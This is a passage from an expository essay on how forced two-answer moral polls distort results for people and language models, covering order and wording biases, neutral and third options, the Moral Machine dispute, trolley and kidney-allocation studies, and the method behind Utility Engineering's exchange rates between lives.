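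A paired comparison avoids part of this problem, because "Which is morally worse, 1 or 2?" contains no proposal to accept or reject and no "yes" or "no". But the position and label of each option still influence the answer, and these effects varied a lot in Huang's study. The same model could favour the first option with one set of labels and the last option with another. A correction that works for one model and prompt may therefore increase the bias in another.

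These biases were strongest when a model was close to undecided. Huang described this with a curve much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model:

p = 1/(1 + e^−((θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's position on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated separately from numerical ratings. The size of the pull is m, its sign depends on which version of the question the model gets, and s measures how gradually the answers change as θ changes. If m and s are both 0.2, an undecided model with θ = 0 favours the action 73 per cent of the time in one version and 27 per cent in the other. At θ = 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 per cent. So easy questions can make a biased model look robust. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas used for every model, and its small average bias seems to have hidden larger ones.

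This is a problem for moral polls, because designers often match scenarios for severity. A model is most likely to be undecided on matched pairs, so the order of the scenarios matters most for those pairs. This may partly explain why reversing the order changed so many of Wasson and colleagues' results.

Reasoning reduced some of the biases but not all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's bias about 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum level of reasoning nearly removed the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning setting rose, but its bias on the ordinary yes/no questions hardly changed.

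Huang also let models state their decision in their own words, and had two other models sort the replies. Both sorting models found a decision in 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The median correlation between the results and the models' numerical ratings was 0.87. A paired poll could use the same method, but one scenario would still have to come first, so the researcher would need to swap their order.

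Most of the study's estimates rest on 18 familiar dilemmas, and more than a million answers can't make up for so few situations. The study also made many comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The pulls of −0.70 and +0.42 are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

### What 70 per cent means

Suppose that 70 per cent of people say that running over a squirrel is worse than cheating at cards, and that a model gives the same answer 70 per cent of the time. Two people picked at random will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but if their views are firm, each will give the same answer whenever we ask. Two answers from the same model will also agree only 58 per cent of the time.

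A single human poll can't show whether people's views are firm. A result of 70 per cent for the squirrel could come from people who each choose it 70 per cent of the time. Repeating some questions shows how much people waver, and the kidney studies suggest that they waver much less than that on most pairs. Repeating questions to a model shows only how much that model wavers, so it is misleading to report 1,000 samples as if they were 1,000 respondents.

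A comparison between people and a model also depends on whether we look at the ranking or the rates. In this invented example, each column gives the percentage who chose the first scenario as worse:

| | Squirrel over cards | Cards over curfew | Squirrel over curfew | Ranking, worst first | Average difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 55 | 60 | Squirrel, cards, curfew | – |
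| Model X | 95 | 95 | 99 | Squirrel, cards, curfew | 39.7 points |
| Model Y | 48 | 48 | 46 | Curfew, cards, squirrel | 9.3 points |

Model X has the same ranking as people, so its rank correlation with them is 1. But it picks one answer almost every time on pairs where people are almost evenly split. Model Y has the reverse ranking, and so a correlation of −1, although its rates are much closer to people's. The correlation alone would make X look like a perfect match and Y a complete failure, even though Y has the smaller average difference from people. Researchers should report both measures, along with the percentages for each pair.

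### Agreement on real dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the rates directly. It used posts from the second half of 2024 from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and others judge whether the poster was in the wrong. One poster had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. Readers judge one person's behaviour rather than compare a pair, but they also have only two answers to choose from, and the same measure of agreement would work for both kinds of poll.

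Because models train on a lot of text from Reddit, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's style. They then asked it three times whether the new version still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each. They put each dilemma to ten models, asking each model as many times as there were human judgements, at a temperature of 1. Their measure of disagreement was the absolute difference between two shares:

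Δ = |share of people who found the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

Averaged over all the dilemmas, Δ was about 0.25 for the best models, which were from OpenAI, and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models did well when at least 90 per cent of people agreed, and got worse as people became more divided. On the most divisive dilemmas, where people split almost evenly, Δ reached about 0.34 for the OpenAI models. If people split exactly evenly, a Δ of 0.34 means that a model gives one of the two answers about 84 per cent of the time.

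Part of this increase is sampling error. Two random samples of 32 from the same evenly divided crowd would differ by about 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.04 if 95 per cent of the crowd agreed. But sampling error is far too small to explain a difference of 0.34.

The pattern shows that the models' answers were more one-sided than the crowd's. It doesn't show that models take the unpopular side on difficult questions, because a model that always sided with the majority would produce the same pattern. Its Δ would be 0.05 when 95 per cent of people agree and 0.45 when 55 per cent agree, so it would score worse as people became more divided.

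This is clearly a fault if a researcher uses the model in place of a survey, because its answers would leave out the views of a large minority. It is less clearly a fault if the model gives advice. A forum member asked about the same dilemma 32 times would probably give nearly the same answer each time, and nobody would criticise them for not reproducing everyone else's views. The commenters were also self-selected, so their split may not match the public's.

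Russo and colleagues reduced the average Δ slightly, to 0.22, by drawing the answers from several models instead of one, though it was still about 0.3 on the most divisive dilemmas. They got a larger improvement by changing the instructions. They counted how often people appealed to values such as autonomy, honesty and compassion when explaining their judgements on each topic, and prompted the models with sets of values drawn from those distributions. They report that this improved agreement with people by 64.3 per cent, so a model's rate depends heavily on what it is prompted to consider.

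## What a two-answer question leaves out

Two people can give the same answer to a forced choice while holding very different views. Suppose a poll asks which of two acts is morally worse. In one, a shop assistant takes £200 from the till. In the other, a woman breaks a promise to spend the afternoon with a dying friend. Five people all choose the broken promise:

| State of mind | What the respondent thinks | If the theft were £210 |
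|---|---|---|
| Clear view | The broken promise is much worse | The promise is still worse |
| Weak view | The broken promise is perhaps a little worse | Might change their mind |
| Equally bad | Neither act is worse than the other, and they are exactly level | The theft is now worse |
| No comparison possible | The acts are too different to rank, or it depends why she broke the promise | Still can't say |
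| Rejection of the question | Nobody should weigh a dying friend against money | Still objects |

The poll records five votes to none that the broken promise is worse, although only two of the five voters think so, and one of those two thinks it is only slightly worse.

Some people who say "it depends" are only missing a fact, and a fuller scenario solves the problem. For example, they may have a clear view once they learn that the woman stayed away because her child was ill. More detail won't necessarily help someone who thinks the two acts can't be ranked.

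### Acts that are neither worse nor equally bad

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two acts may not be equally bad even if neither is worse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) trace a well-known version to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too.

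The argument works in the same way for wrongs, with a slightly worse act in place of a slightly better career:

1. Stealing £200 is neither worse nor less bad than breaking the promise.
2. Stealing £210 is worse than stealing £200.
3. Stealing £210 is not worse than breaking the promise.

If stealing £200 and breaking the promise were equally bad, anything worse than the theft would also be worse than the broken promise. Stealing £210 would then be worse than breaking the promise, which contradicts the third premise. So stealing £200 and breaking the promise are not equally bad, and by the first premise neither is worse.

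The third premise is the easiest to doubt. The extra £10 may make the theft worse than the broken promise by an amount too small for us to detect. "Worse than" may also be vague, like "bald". One of the three ordinary relations would then hold between the acts, but it would be indeterminate which one. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from real incomparability.

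Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepted the small-improvement argument but denied that the items must be incomparable. She proposed a fourth relation, "on a par", for things that we can compare even though neither is better and they are not equally good. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, she imagined a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare the last sculptor with Mozart, and a small difference in one respect shouldn't make a comparison impossible, so we can compare Michelangelo with Mozart too.

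In our example, stealing a penny is clearly less bad than breaking the promise. If we raise the amount a penny at a time, no single penny seems enough to make the two acts incomparable, so stealing £200 should still be comparable with breaking the promise. A familiar objection is that the same kind of reasoning fails for baldness, since removing one hair never seems to make anyone bald but removing enough hairs does. Boot agrees with Raz that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability rather than a fourth relation.

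Whichever of these views is right, someone who can't say which act is worse hasn't necessarily judged them equally bad. A poll that adds only "equally bad" as a third answer would therefore still misrepresent some respondents.

### Comparisons that people object to making

Some respondents could make a comparison but think it would be wrong to. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, which rules out weighing it against ordinary goods.

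In the first experiment, students from campus political groups judged a list of purchases. Some were routine, such as food or a lawyer's services, and others were of things not legally for sale, such as votes, organs for transplant and the right to adopt an orphan. On an outrage scale from 1 to 7, the forbidden purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians hardly objected to either kind, although the sample included only 12 of them.

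The second experiment tested whether people object to the weighing itself. The researchers gave 228 people a story about a hospital director. In some versions he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In others he had to choose which of two sick boys would get the only liver. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose Johnny's transplant over the other spending, and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. With two boys, long thought lowered average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

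A forced choice can require respondents to do what these readers condemned in the director. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children or on acts of friendship find the question itself offensive. But someone who holds a child's life sacred may still choose Johnny over the million dollars at once, and the vote would look like a strong preference on a scale that also includes money. Such votes can't be used to work out how many dollars the respondent thinks a child is worth, because the respondent rejects the idea that a child has a price.

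Most pairs in a poll of moral wrongs probably resemble the choice between two boys more than the choice between a boy and money. Cruelty to an animal and betrayal of a friend both violate values people take seriously, and readers approved of careful thought in such cases. Outright rejection of the question is therefore probably a bigger problem for polls that mix lives with money. This is an inference, because Tetlock and colleagues measured reactions to other people's decisions and to proposed purchases, not refusals to answer a poll.

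People's objections are also less fixed than they sound. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a forbidden trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, in The MIT Press Reader, points out that appealing to a sacred value can save people the effort of a difficult trade-off and still let them feel that they are doing the right thing. A refusal to choose may therefore reflect a principle, a wish not to think about the question, or both.

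### How forcing can reverse a result

Suppose that 30 people in 100 find X worse, 20 find Y worse and 50 find them equally bad. If the poll accepts all three answers, X leads Y by 30 to 20. If it accepts only two, the result depends on what the other 50 do:

| Votes of the 50 who find them equal | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25 for X, 25 for Y | 55 | 45 |
| 20 for X, 30 for Y | 50 | 50 |
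| 10 for X, 40 for Y | 40 | 60 |

Suppose 30 per cent of people think tax fraud is worse than kicking a dog, 20 per cent think the opposite, and 50 per cent think the two are equally bad. With only two answers on offer, this last group still has to choose one. If they split evenly, tax fraud gets 55 per cent and the order is preserved. But kicking a dog is easier to picture, and if four in five of them choose it for that reason, tax fraud gets 40 per cent and the order flips, although nobody's moral opinion has changed.

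X's share of the forced vote is x + qn, where x is the share of respondents who find X worse, n is the share who find the two equal, and q is the proportion of that neutral group who choose X. In this example it is 0.3 + 0.5q, so X's share rises from 30 to 80 per cent as q rises from 0 to 1, and X wins only if q is above 0.4. If more than half of all respondents find X worse, X wins however the neutral group votes, but we can't tell from a forced vote whether more than half do.

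A vivid scenario can gain votes in every pair it appears in. If half the respondents are neutral on each pair, and four in five of them, rather than one in two, choose the vivid scenario, its selection rate rises by 15 percentage points. In a list of 50 scenarios with rates spread evenly from 20 to 80 per cent, that increase would move a scenario in the middle up about twelve places.

### What swapping the order can fix

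Showing each pair in both orders removes one kind of lean. The table uses the same 100 people and shows the percentage who choose X:

| How the neutral half choose | X shown first | X shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Four in five pick whichever comes first | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Four in five pick Y because it is vivid | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Averaging the two orders cancels the bias towards the first position, as it did for model B in the previous section, but not the bias towards vivid content, because the dog is just as easy to picture when it comes second.

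People with a clear view give the same answer in either order, so a gap of 30 points between the two orders means that at least 30 per cent of respondents had no clear view (apart from sampling error, if different people see each order). A small gap doesn't show that most respondents had a clear view. In the last row of the table there is no gap, although half the respondents think the acts are equally bad.

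### The case for forcing a choice

A neutral answer protects people who have no opinion, but it can also hide real opinions. Suppose that out of 100 people, 10 are sure X is worse, 10 are sure Y is worse, and the other 80 have only a slight leaning, 60 towards X and 20 towards Y. A forced choice gives X a lead of 70 to 30. If all 80 chose "equally bad" when it was offered, X and Y would tie at 10 each, and the leaning towards X would disappear from the results. Someone studying small differences has a good reason to ask which way people lean.

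Neutral answers also give people a way to avoid effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that when a good answer takes a lot of thought, some respondents settle for one that is merely acceptable, which survey researchers call satisficing. In the experiments in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and respondents chose it more often later in a survey, as we would expect if some people used it as a shortcut. "Equally bad" doesn't mean the same as "no opinion", but a tired respondent could use it in the same way.

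Removing the neutral answer doesn't force anyone to think harder. A respondent who wants to finish quickly can choose the first scenario every time, but if the poll uses both orders equally, these votes only pull the result towards 50 per cent. Offering a neutral answer creates a bigger problem, because it loses the opinions of people who would have thought about the question if they had been made to choose.

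Forced choice also has a mathematical defence, which *Utility Engineering* relied on for its study of language models' preferences. The paper's random utility model is Thurstone's bell-curve model with a separate average μ and spread σ for each outcome:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

When the averages are equal, the formula gives 50 per cent, so an indifferent respondent who chooses at random needs no third answer. But a nearly even split can also come from large spreads. If the averages differ by 1, the formula gives 84 per cent when the square root is 1, and only 54 per cent when it is 10. The formula also can't represent two outcomes as incomparable, because either one average is higher or the two are equal. The paper acknowledges that someone might leave some pairs undecided, which it calls "preferential gaps", but its template accepted only "A" or "B".

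The researchers asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. The researchers concluded that models can express indifference by always picking A or always picking B, instead of choosing at random. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50:50 split, and the researchers found that this made the models' other choices easier to predict.

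The evidence doesn't show that the model is using a strategy to communicate indifference. A simple bias towards "A" would produce the same answers, since Huang found that such biases matter most when a model is close to undecided.

The example also doesn't show that GPT-4o valued the two prizes equally. If it did, offering $3,100 should make it choose the money in both orders. The reported steps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to test this. Even if GPT-4o still answered "A" both times at $3,100, we couldn't tell whether it found the prizes incomparable or had a slight preference that was weaker than its tendency to answer "A". Offering a third answer may not resolve this either, since two models in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) almost never said "can't decide" about options that were incomparable.

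### The dispute over *Utility Engineering*

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that a person who finds the premise of a two-answer question flawed, or would prefer to do nothing, might pick an option only because they have to. Their answer would then have almost no connection to what they would do in a real situation, and the commenter expected the same of language models. Matricejacobine, a mathematics student, replied that forced answers like these wouldn't follow the rules of expected utility as closely as the answers in the paper did. The first commenter said the answers might be consistent within this narrow setup and still not carry over to other situations.

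One of the paper's researchers then defended the format, writing that people who are indifferent also have to pick something and that random utility models correctly record this as indifference, "so there's no issue here". Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, made a similar point about order effects to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous critic who had rerun some of the experiments. Nostalgebraist disagreed with him about much else but thought the argument about neutrality made a lot of sense.

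The defence works for respondents who are indifferent between the two options, but the commenter had described someone who rejects the question. Instead of choosing at random, that person might follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the option with more survivors, and so answer very consistently while still objecting to the choice. Consistency is good evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary, but it can't show that the respondent accepts the comparison.

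matricejacobine also argued that order effects are just one of many sources of variation in a random utility model. This is reasonable for a lean towards position once the researchers have averaged the two orders. A lean towards vivid content is different, because it raises the scenario's average μ, and the model then treats it as a real preference.

The defenders of forced choice are therefore right if people without a view split evenly, or if they favour an answer only because it comes first or second and the poll balances the order. They are also right if the poll aims to find out what people would do if they had to act, since a doctor with one liver and two patients has to choose even if both choices seem equally bad. The critics are right if the content of one scenario draws people without a view towards it, or if the poll is meant to measure how many people have a view. A neutral answer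 works only if the people who choose it have no leaning and aren't just saving effort.

Forced votes alone can't show which of these conditions holds. In the example of X and Y, a researcher who sees only that Y won by 60 to 40 can't tell that more people found X worse. To find out, the researcher has to let at least some respondents say that neither act is worse, and can then use a scoring model that allows for ties.

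## What happened when people were given more than two answers

### Whom a driverless car should spare

The Moral Machine was a website that polled people about crashes involving driverless cars, and researchers later put its scenarios to language models. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 accidents, and in each one the visitor had to choose whether the car stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another.

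The accidents varied in nine respects, such as the age, sex and number of the possible victims. For each one, the researchers estimated how much it changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other eight. Visitors strongly favoured people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old, and pedestrians who crossed legally over those who didn't. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high social status. Visitors who thought a car should ignore such things had no way to tell the researchers.

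Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added a third answer. Their main study had 2,352 participants from the US and the UK, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. It asked one question on each of eight of the nine respects. On age, for example, 1,129 people chose between killing children to save elderly people and killing elderly people to save children. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

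When people had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine. When they could also choose equal treatment, it was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. The change was largest for sex. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent would save women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment chose it.

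This is a real case of the lean described in the previous section, where a forced vote equals x + qn. Here x, the share who would save women even with three answers, is at most 2.1 per cent, and n, the share who would choose equal treatment, is 97.9 per cent. If the two groups of participants were alike, q, the share of people favouring equal treatment who pick women when that answer is missing, must be between 87 and 90 per cent. If those people had tossed a coin, the forced vote would have been close to even. Adding the third answer changed the winner from women to equal treatment. The other two answers got only about 26 votes between them in the three-answer group, too few to show reliably whether women still came ahead of men.

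Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed, and "treat equally" was a third way to program them. Adding it changed the problem people were judging, whereas a neutral answer such as "equally bad" would have changed only how they reported their judgement of the two original options. Someone could think that a child's death is worse than an old man's and still want cars to ignore age, perhaps because they don't trust a car company to rank people. So we can't conclude that 97.9 per cent of people think the death of a man and the death of a woman are equally bad.

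### The reply from the Moral Machine team

The Moral Machine researchers argued in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the first two answers used the word "kill" and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. They said it would have been just as accurate to write that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording with 843 Americans. Its third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it in the questions about sex, fitness and status, but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare the law-abiding. Awad and colleagues calculated that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. The sample could explain some of that drop, since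 these participants came from an online panel in one country.

The reply also reported unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set nine sliders, one for each respect. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant that age shouldn't matter. The table compares the most common slider settings, from 585,531 visitors, with the other results.

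| | Favoured in the Moral Machine | Most common of three answers | Most common slider setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Equal (97.9%; second wording 92.6%) | Equal |
| Fitness | The fit | Equal (second wording 88.8%) | Equal |
| Social status | High status | Equal (second wording 84.7%) | Equal |
| Age | The young | Equal (about 80%) | The young |
| Obeying the law | The law-abiding | Equal (second wording: the law-abiding, 53.1%) | The law-abiding |
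| Passengers or pedestrians | Pedestrians | Equal | Equal |
| Swerving or not | Not swerving | Equal | Equal |
| Number of people | More | More | More |

The sliders were also biased, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's forced choices rather than at the midpoint. The midpoint had no label, so a visitor who wanted equal treatment often had to find the midpoint and move the slider there. Awad and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the sliders that visitors had moved, and found much the same pattern.

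One method therefore made equal treatment look attractive and the other made it slightly awkward to choose, so the results they share are fairly reliable. Most people don't want cars to favour women, the fit or people of high status, and it was a mistake to infer from the forced choices that they did. Both methods also confirm that people want to save more lives. Preferences about age remain unclear, because about 80 per cent of people chose equal treatment in one study, but the most common slider setting in the other favoured the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may not have a settled preference for either method to measure.

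They also argued that the two-answer format left some room for equal treatment. Every accident varied in at least two respects, so visitors who wanted to ignore age could have decided on another basis. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference about age. This is true in principle, but the results for social status suggest that people don't manage to ignore a trait in this way. Visitors favoured high-status victims in their forced choices, yet when they later used the sliders, their most common answer was equal treatment.

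A poll with only two answers can show that people want equality if one of the answers offers it. In their last study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions would depend only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, while the other's would also depend on people's age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9 per cent of the votes.

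A car can treat people equally in more than one way. If it is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man, it could pick at random, take turns from one accident to the next, or always stay on course. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, used each of these rules as the third answer in dilemmas about age, sex and status. People mostly preferred an impartial rule, and they found staying on course the most attractive. In this example, staying on course kills the woman, as would a rule of saving men. A forced choice between the two victims therefore can't distinguish someone who favours men from someone who thinks the car shouldn't intervene.

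### Compromises in a war

Some moral problems have solutions between the two extremes. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war that it is certain to win. The country can fight on with conventional weapons, which kills only soldiers, bomb civilians until the enemy surrenders, which kills fewer people in total, or do some of each. In one scenario, these options would kill four million soldiers, two million civilians, or two million soldiers and one million civilians.

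Each person answered 21 scenarios twice, and the numbers differed from one scenario to the next. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Fifteen of the scenarios had at least one intermediate option.

Seventy-one per cent of people made a compromise judgement in at least one round. In each version of the story, 85 per cent of those who compromised did so at least three times, so few of them had merely clicked on the wrong answer once.

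The researchers then tested whether each person's answers were consistent. Take two of their scenarios:

| | At risk | Possible results (civilians spared and soldiers saved, in millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 2 million civilians, 7 million soldiers | 2 and 0; 1 and 3; 0 and 7 |
| Scenario 2 | 3 million civilians, 6 million soldiers | 3 and 0; 2 and 2; 1 and 4; 0 and 6 |

Suppose someone picks "1 and 3" in the first scenario and "0 and 6" in the second. In the first, they give up four million soldiers to spare a million civilians. In the second, they refuse to give up even two million soldiers to spare a million civilians. If saving more people is always better, no ranking of the results fits both choices. Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The rule also covers longer chains of choices, so a set of 21 answers can break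 it up to 152 times.

It was important to test the people who compromised separately, because someone who gives the same extreme answer every time can't contradict themselves. In the version with unwilling civilians and conscripts, 59 per cent of the compromisers never broke the rule, and 92 per cent broke it seven times or fewer. Simulated people who answered at random broke it a median of 61 times. The compromisers also did better than simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random slip, of whom 39 per cent never broke the rule.

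Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people weigh the two groups' lives by intuition and choose whatever seems most right. They claim that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, but some of the consistent compromisers may have been following a simple one, such as always sparing half of the civilians and half of the soldiers. Someone who does this is choosing as if to maximise the product of the two numbers spared, so apart from rounding they will pass the test. This rule can't explain all the results, because people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. People also took account of who was willing to fight. In 69 per cent of cases, a person never spared more of a group when it was willing than when it was unwilling.

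The results started a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene. In his theory, an emotional reaction makes people feel that harming a bystander is forbidden, while they use slower reasoning to count the lives saved. Guzmán's team took this to imply that people can't balance the two. Greene objected that his theory allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), the team answered that the theory can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. That answer is weaker if some people were choosing a midpoint between the extremes, since they could do so by conscious reasoning.

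Partial bombing is a separate course of action, so people who chose it weren't necessarily undecided between the extremes. Many of them might have had a firm view if those had been the only options. The study can't show whether offering compromises changed which extreme ranked higher, because no scenario appeared both with and without them. Only the six scenarios with a million civilians at risk had just two options, because rounding to whole millions left nothing in between. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same dilemmas in both forms, which allows a direct comparison.

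### A third track for the trolley

In the usual trolley problem, a bystander can let a trolley kill five people or turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added a third option, in which the bystander turns the trolley onto himself. She argued that someone who wouldn't give up his own life to save the five has no right to take a stranger's life to save them, even when he can't sacrifice himself.

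Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser asked people online to choose among the three options. When asked what "you" should do, 48 per cent chose to kill the stranger, 33.7 per cent to sacrifice themselves and 18.2 per cent to do nothing. Killing the stranger was still far more popular than doing nothing, as it usually is with two options, which seems to count against Thomson.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, objected that her argument was about the original problem, and that the right test was to see how people answered it after thinking about self-sacrifice. He recruited 152 people and varied what they saw before the two-option question:

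| Question before the two-option problem | People | Would turn the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 66.7% |
| Three options, including self-sacrifice | 75 | 38.7% |
| Three options, with a stranger on each side track | 32 | 56.3% |

The ranking of the two original answers reversed, and chance is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between the first two rows. People could no longer choose self-sacrifice when they gave these answers, so just considering it seems to have changed their view of the other two.

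Di Nucci included the last row to check whether the change came from the self-sacrifice option or would follow any earlier question with three options. But 38.7 and 56.3 per cent are only about 1.7 standard errors apart in samples this small, so the check is inconclusive.

His figures for the three-option question also conflict with the earlier ones. Doing nothing was the most common answer among people who saw that question first, with 37 choosing it, while 26 would kill the stranger and 11 would sacrifice themselves. The wording was the same as Huebner and Hauser's, so the samples probably differed in some other way. Among those who had already answered the two-option question, 30 had chosen to turn the trolley onto the stranger and 15 to do nothing. Once they could turn it onto themselves, those numbers fell to 15 and 14. Nearly all of those who chose to sacrifice themselves seem to have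 been willing to turn the trolley onto the stranger before.

Wiegmann and Meyer studied the version in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge. Most people reject pushing him. The philosopher Peter Unger had predicted that they would favour it over doing nothing if the story contained more options. His own materials had no significant effect, but in adapted versions the extra options made people more likely to prefer pushing to doing nothing.

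These experiments cast doubt on using polls about pairs to predict choices among several actions. The Bradley-Terry model, for instance, assumes that a third option does not affect how the other two compare.

### Flipping a coin for a kidney

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. All 122 participants judged the same 15 pairs, but only 62 of them could also answer "flip a coin".

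| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Three answers | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

In each of the 15 pairs, both groups favoured the same patient, but the two-answer vote could overstate how much people agreed. In one pair, the two-answer group gave the kidney to one patient by 54 votes to 6, which looks nearly unanimous. In the group that could also choose to flip a coin, most people (35) chose the coin flip, and only 22 chose that patient.

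The researchers tested whether people flip a coin only when they have no preference. If so, splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients should give the same result as forcing people to choose. The even split gave the more popular patients 77 per cent of the votes, but they got 83 per cent when people had to choose. By the formula used above for men and women, about 71 per cent of the people who flipped would have picked the more popular patient if forced to choose. The researchers' significance test treats each person's 15 answers as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. They also warn that we can't safely name a winner without knowing why people flipped, although the winner didn't change in any of their pairs.

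Like equal treatment by a car, flipping a coin is a new course of action that can also serve as a neutral answer. Some people may flip because they think the patients have equal claims, and others because they don't want to be responsible for a death. In a second experiment, the researchers compared models of five possible reasons for flipping. Each person judged 40 random pairs, and 106 people used the coin at least once. Each model assigns every patient a value u, based on the patient's details, and every answer a score. The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three answers' scores. The researchers fitted the threshold λ separately for each person and model.

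| Reason for flipping a coin | Score for choosing patient i over j | Score for the coin | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | u(i) − u(j) | λ | 29 people |
| The patients are too different | u(i) − u(j) | twice the gap in value, minus λ | 11 |
| Neither patient has a strong enough claim | u(i) | λ | 8 |
| Both patients have strong claims | u(i) | twice the lower value, minus λ | 22 |
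| Neither patient is better in every respect | i's smallest advantage on any detail | λ | 0 |

If λ is 1 in the first model, the chance that someone chooses to flip a coin is 57 per cent when one patient's value is higher by 0.2, and 12 per cent when it is higher by 3. This fits the researchers' observation that most people would flip a coin between two patients who differed only by one drink a week, though they overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to pick one.

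Other models, usually a neural network that doesn't explain the flips, fitted the remaining 36 people best. No single explanation worked for everyone, but the evidence that different people had different reasons is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. The two most successful of the five models typically assigned a probability of 43 or 44 per cent to the answer the person chose, compared with 41 per cent for a standard model of choice and 33 per cent for guessing. These margins are so small that the model that fitted a particular person best may have done so by chance.

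All five models also assume that each person has fixed values for the patients' details. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds about which details mattered while explaining their choices between kidney patients. One person said a patient's working hours shouldn't count, then used them to judge how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Someone in that position might flip a coin because they haven't yet decided what to compare.

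## What happened when language models were given more than two answers

### From two answers to an exchange rate

The exchange rates between lives in *Utility Engineering* came entirely from questions with two answers. The researchers' standard method was to ask a model about a pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and to turn the answers into scores with Thurstone's model. The curve they fitted to each country's scores had this form:

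score = a × ln N + b

Here N is the number of people saved, and a measures how quickly the score rises with N. Since ln 1 is 0, b is the score for saving one person. To find out how many American lives are worth one Japanese life, we look for the N at which the American curve reaches Japan's score for one life:

N = e^((b(Japan) − b(US))/a(US))

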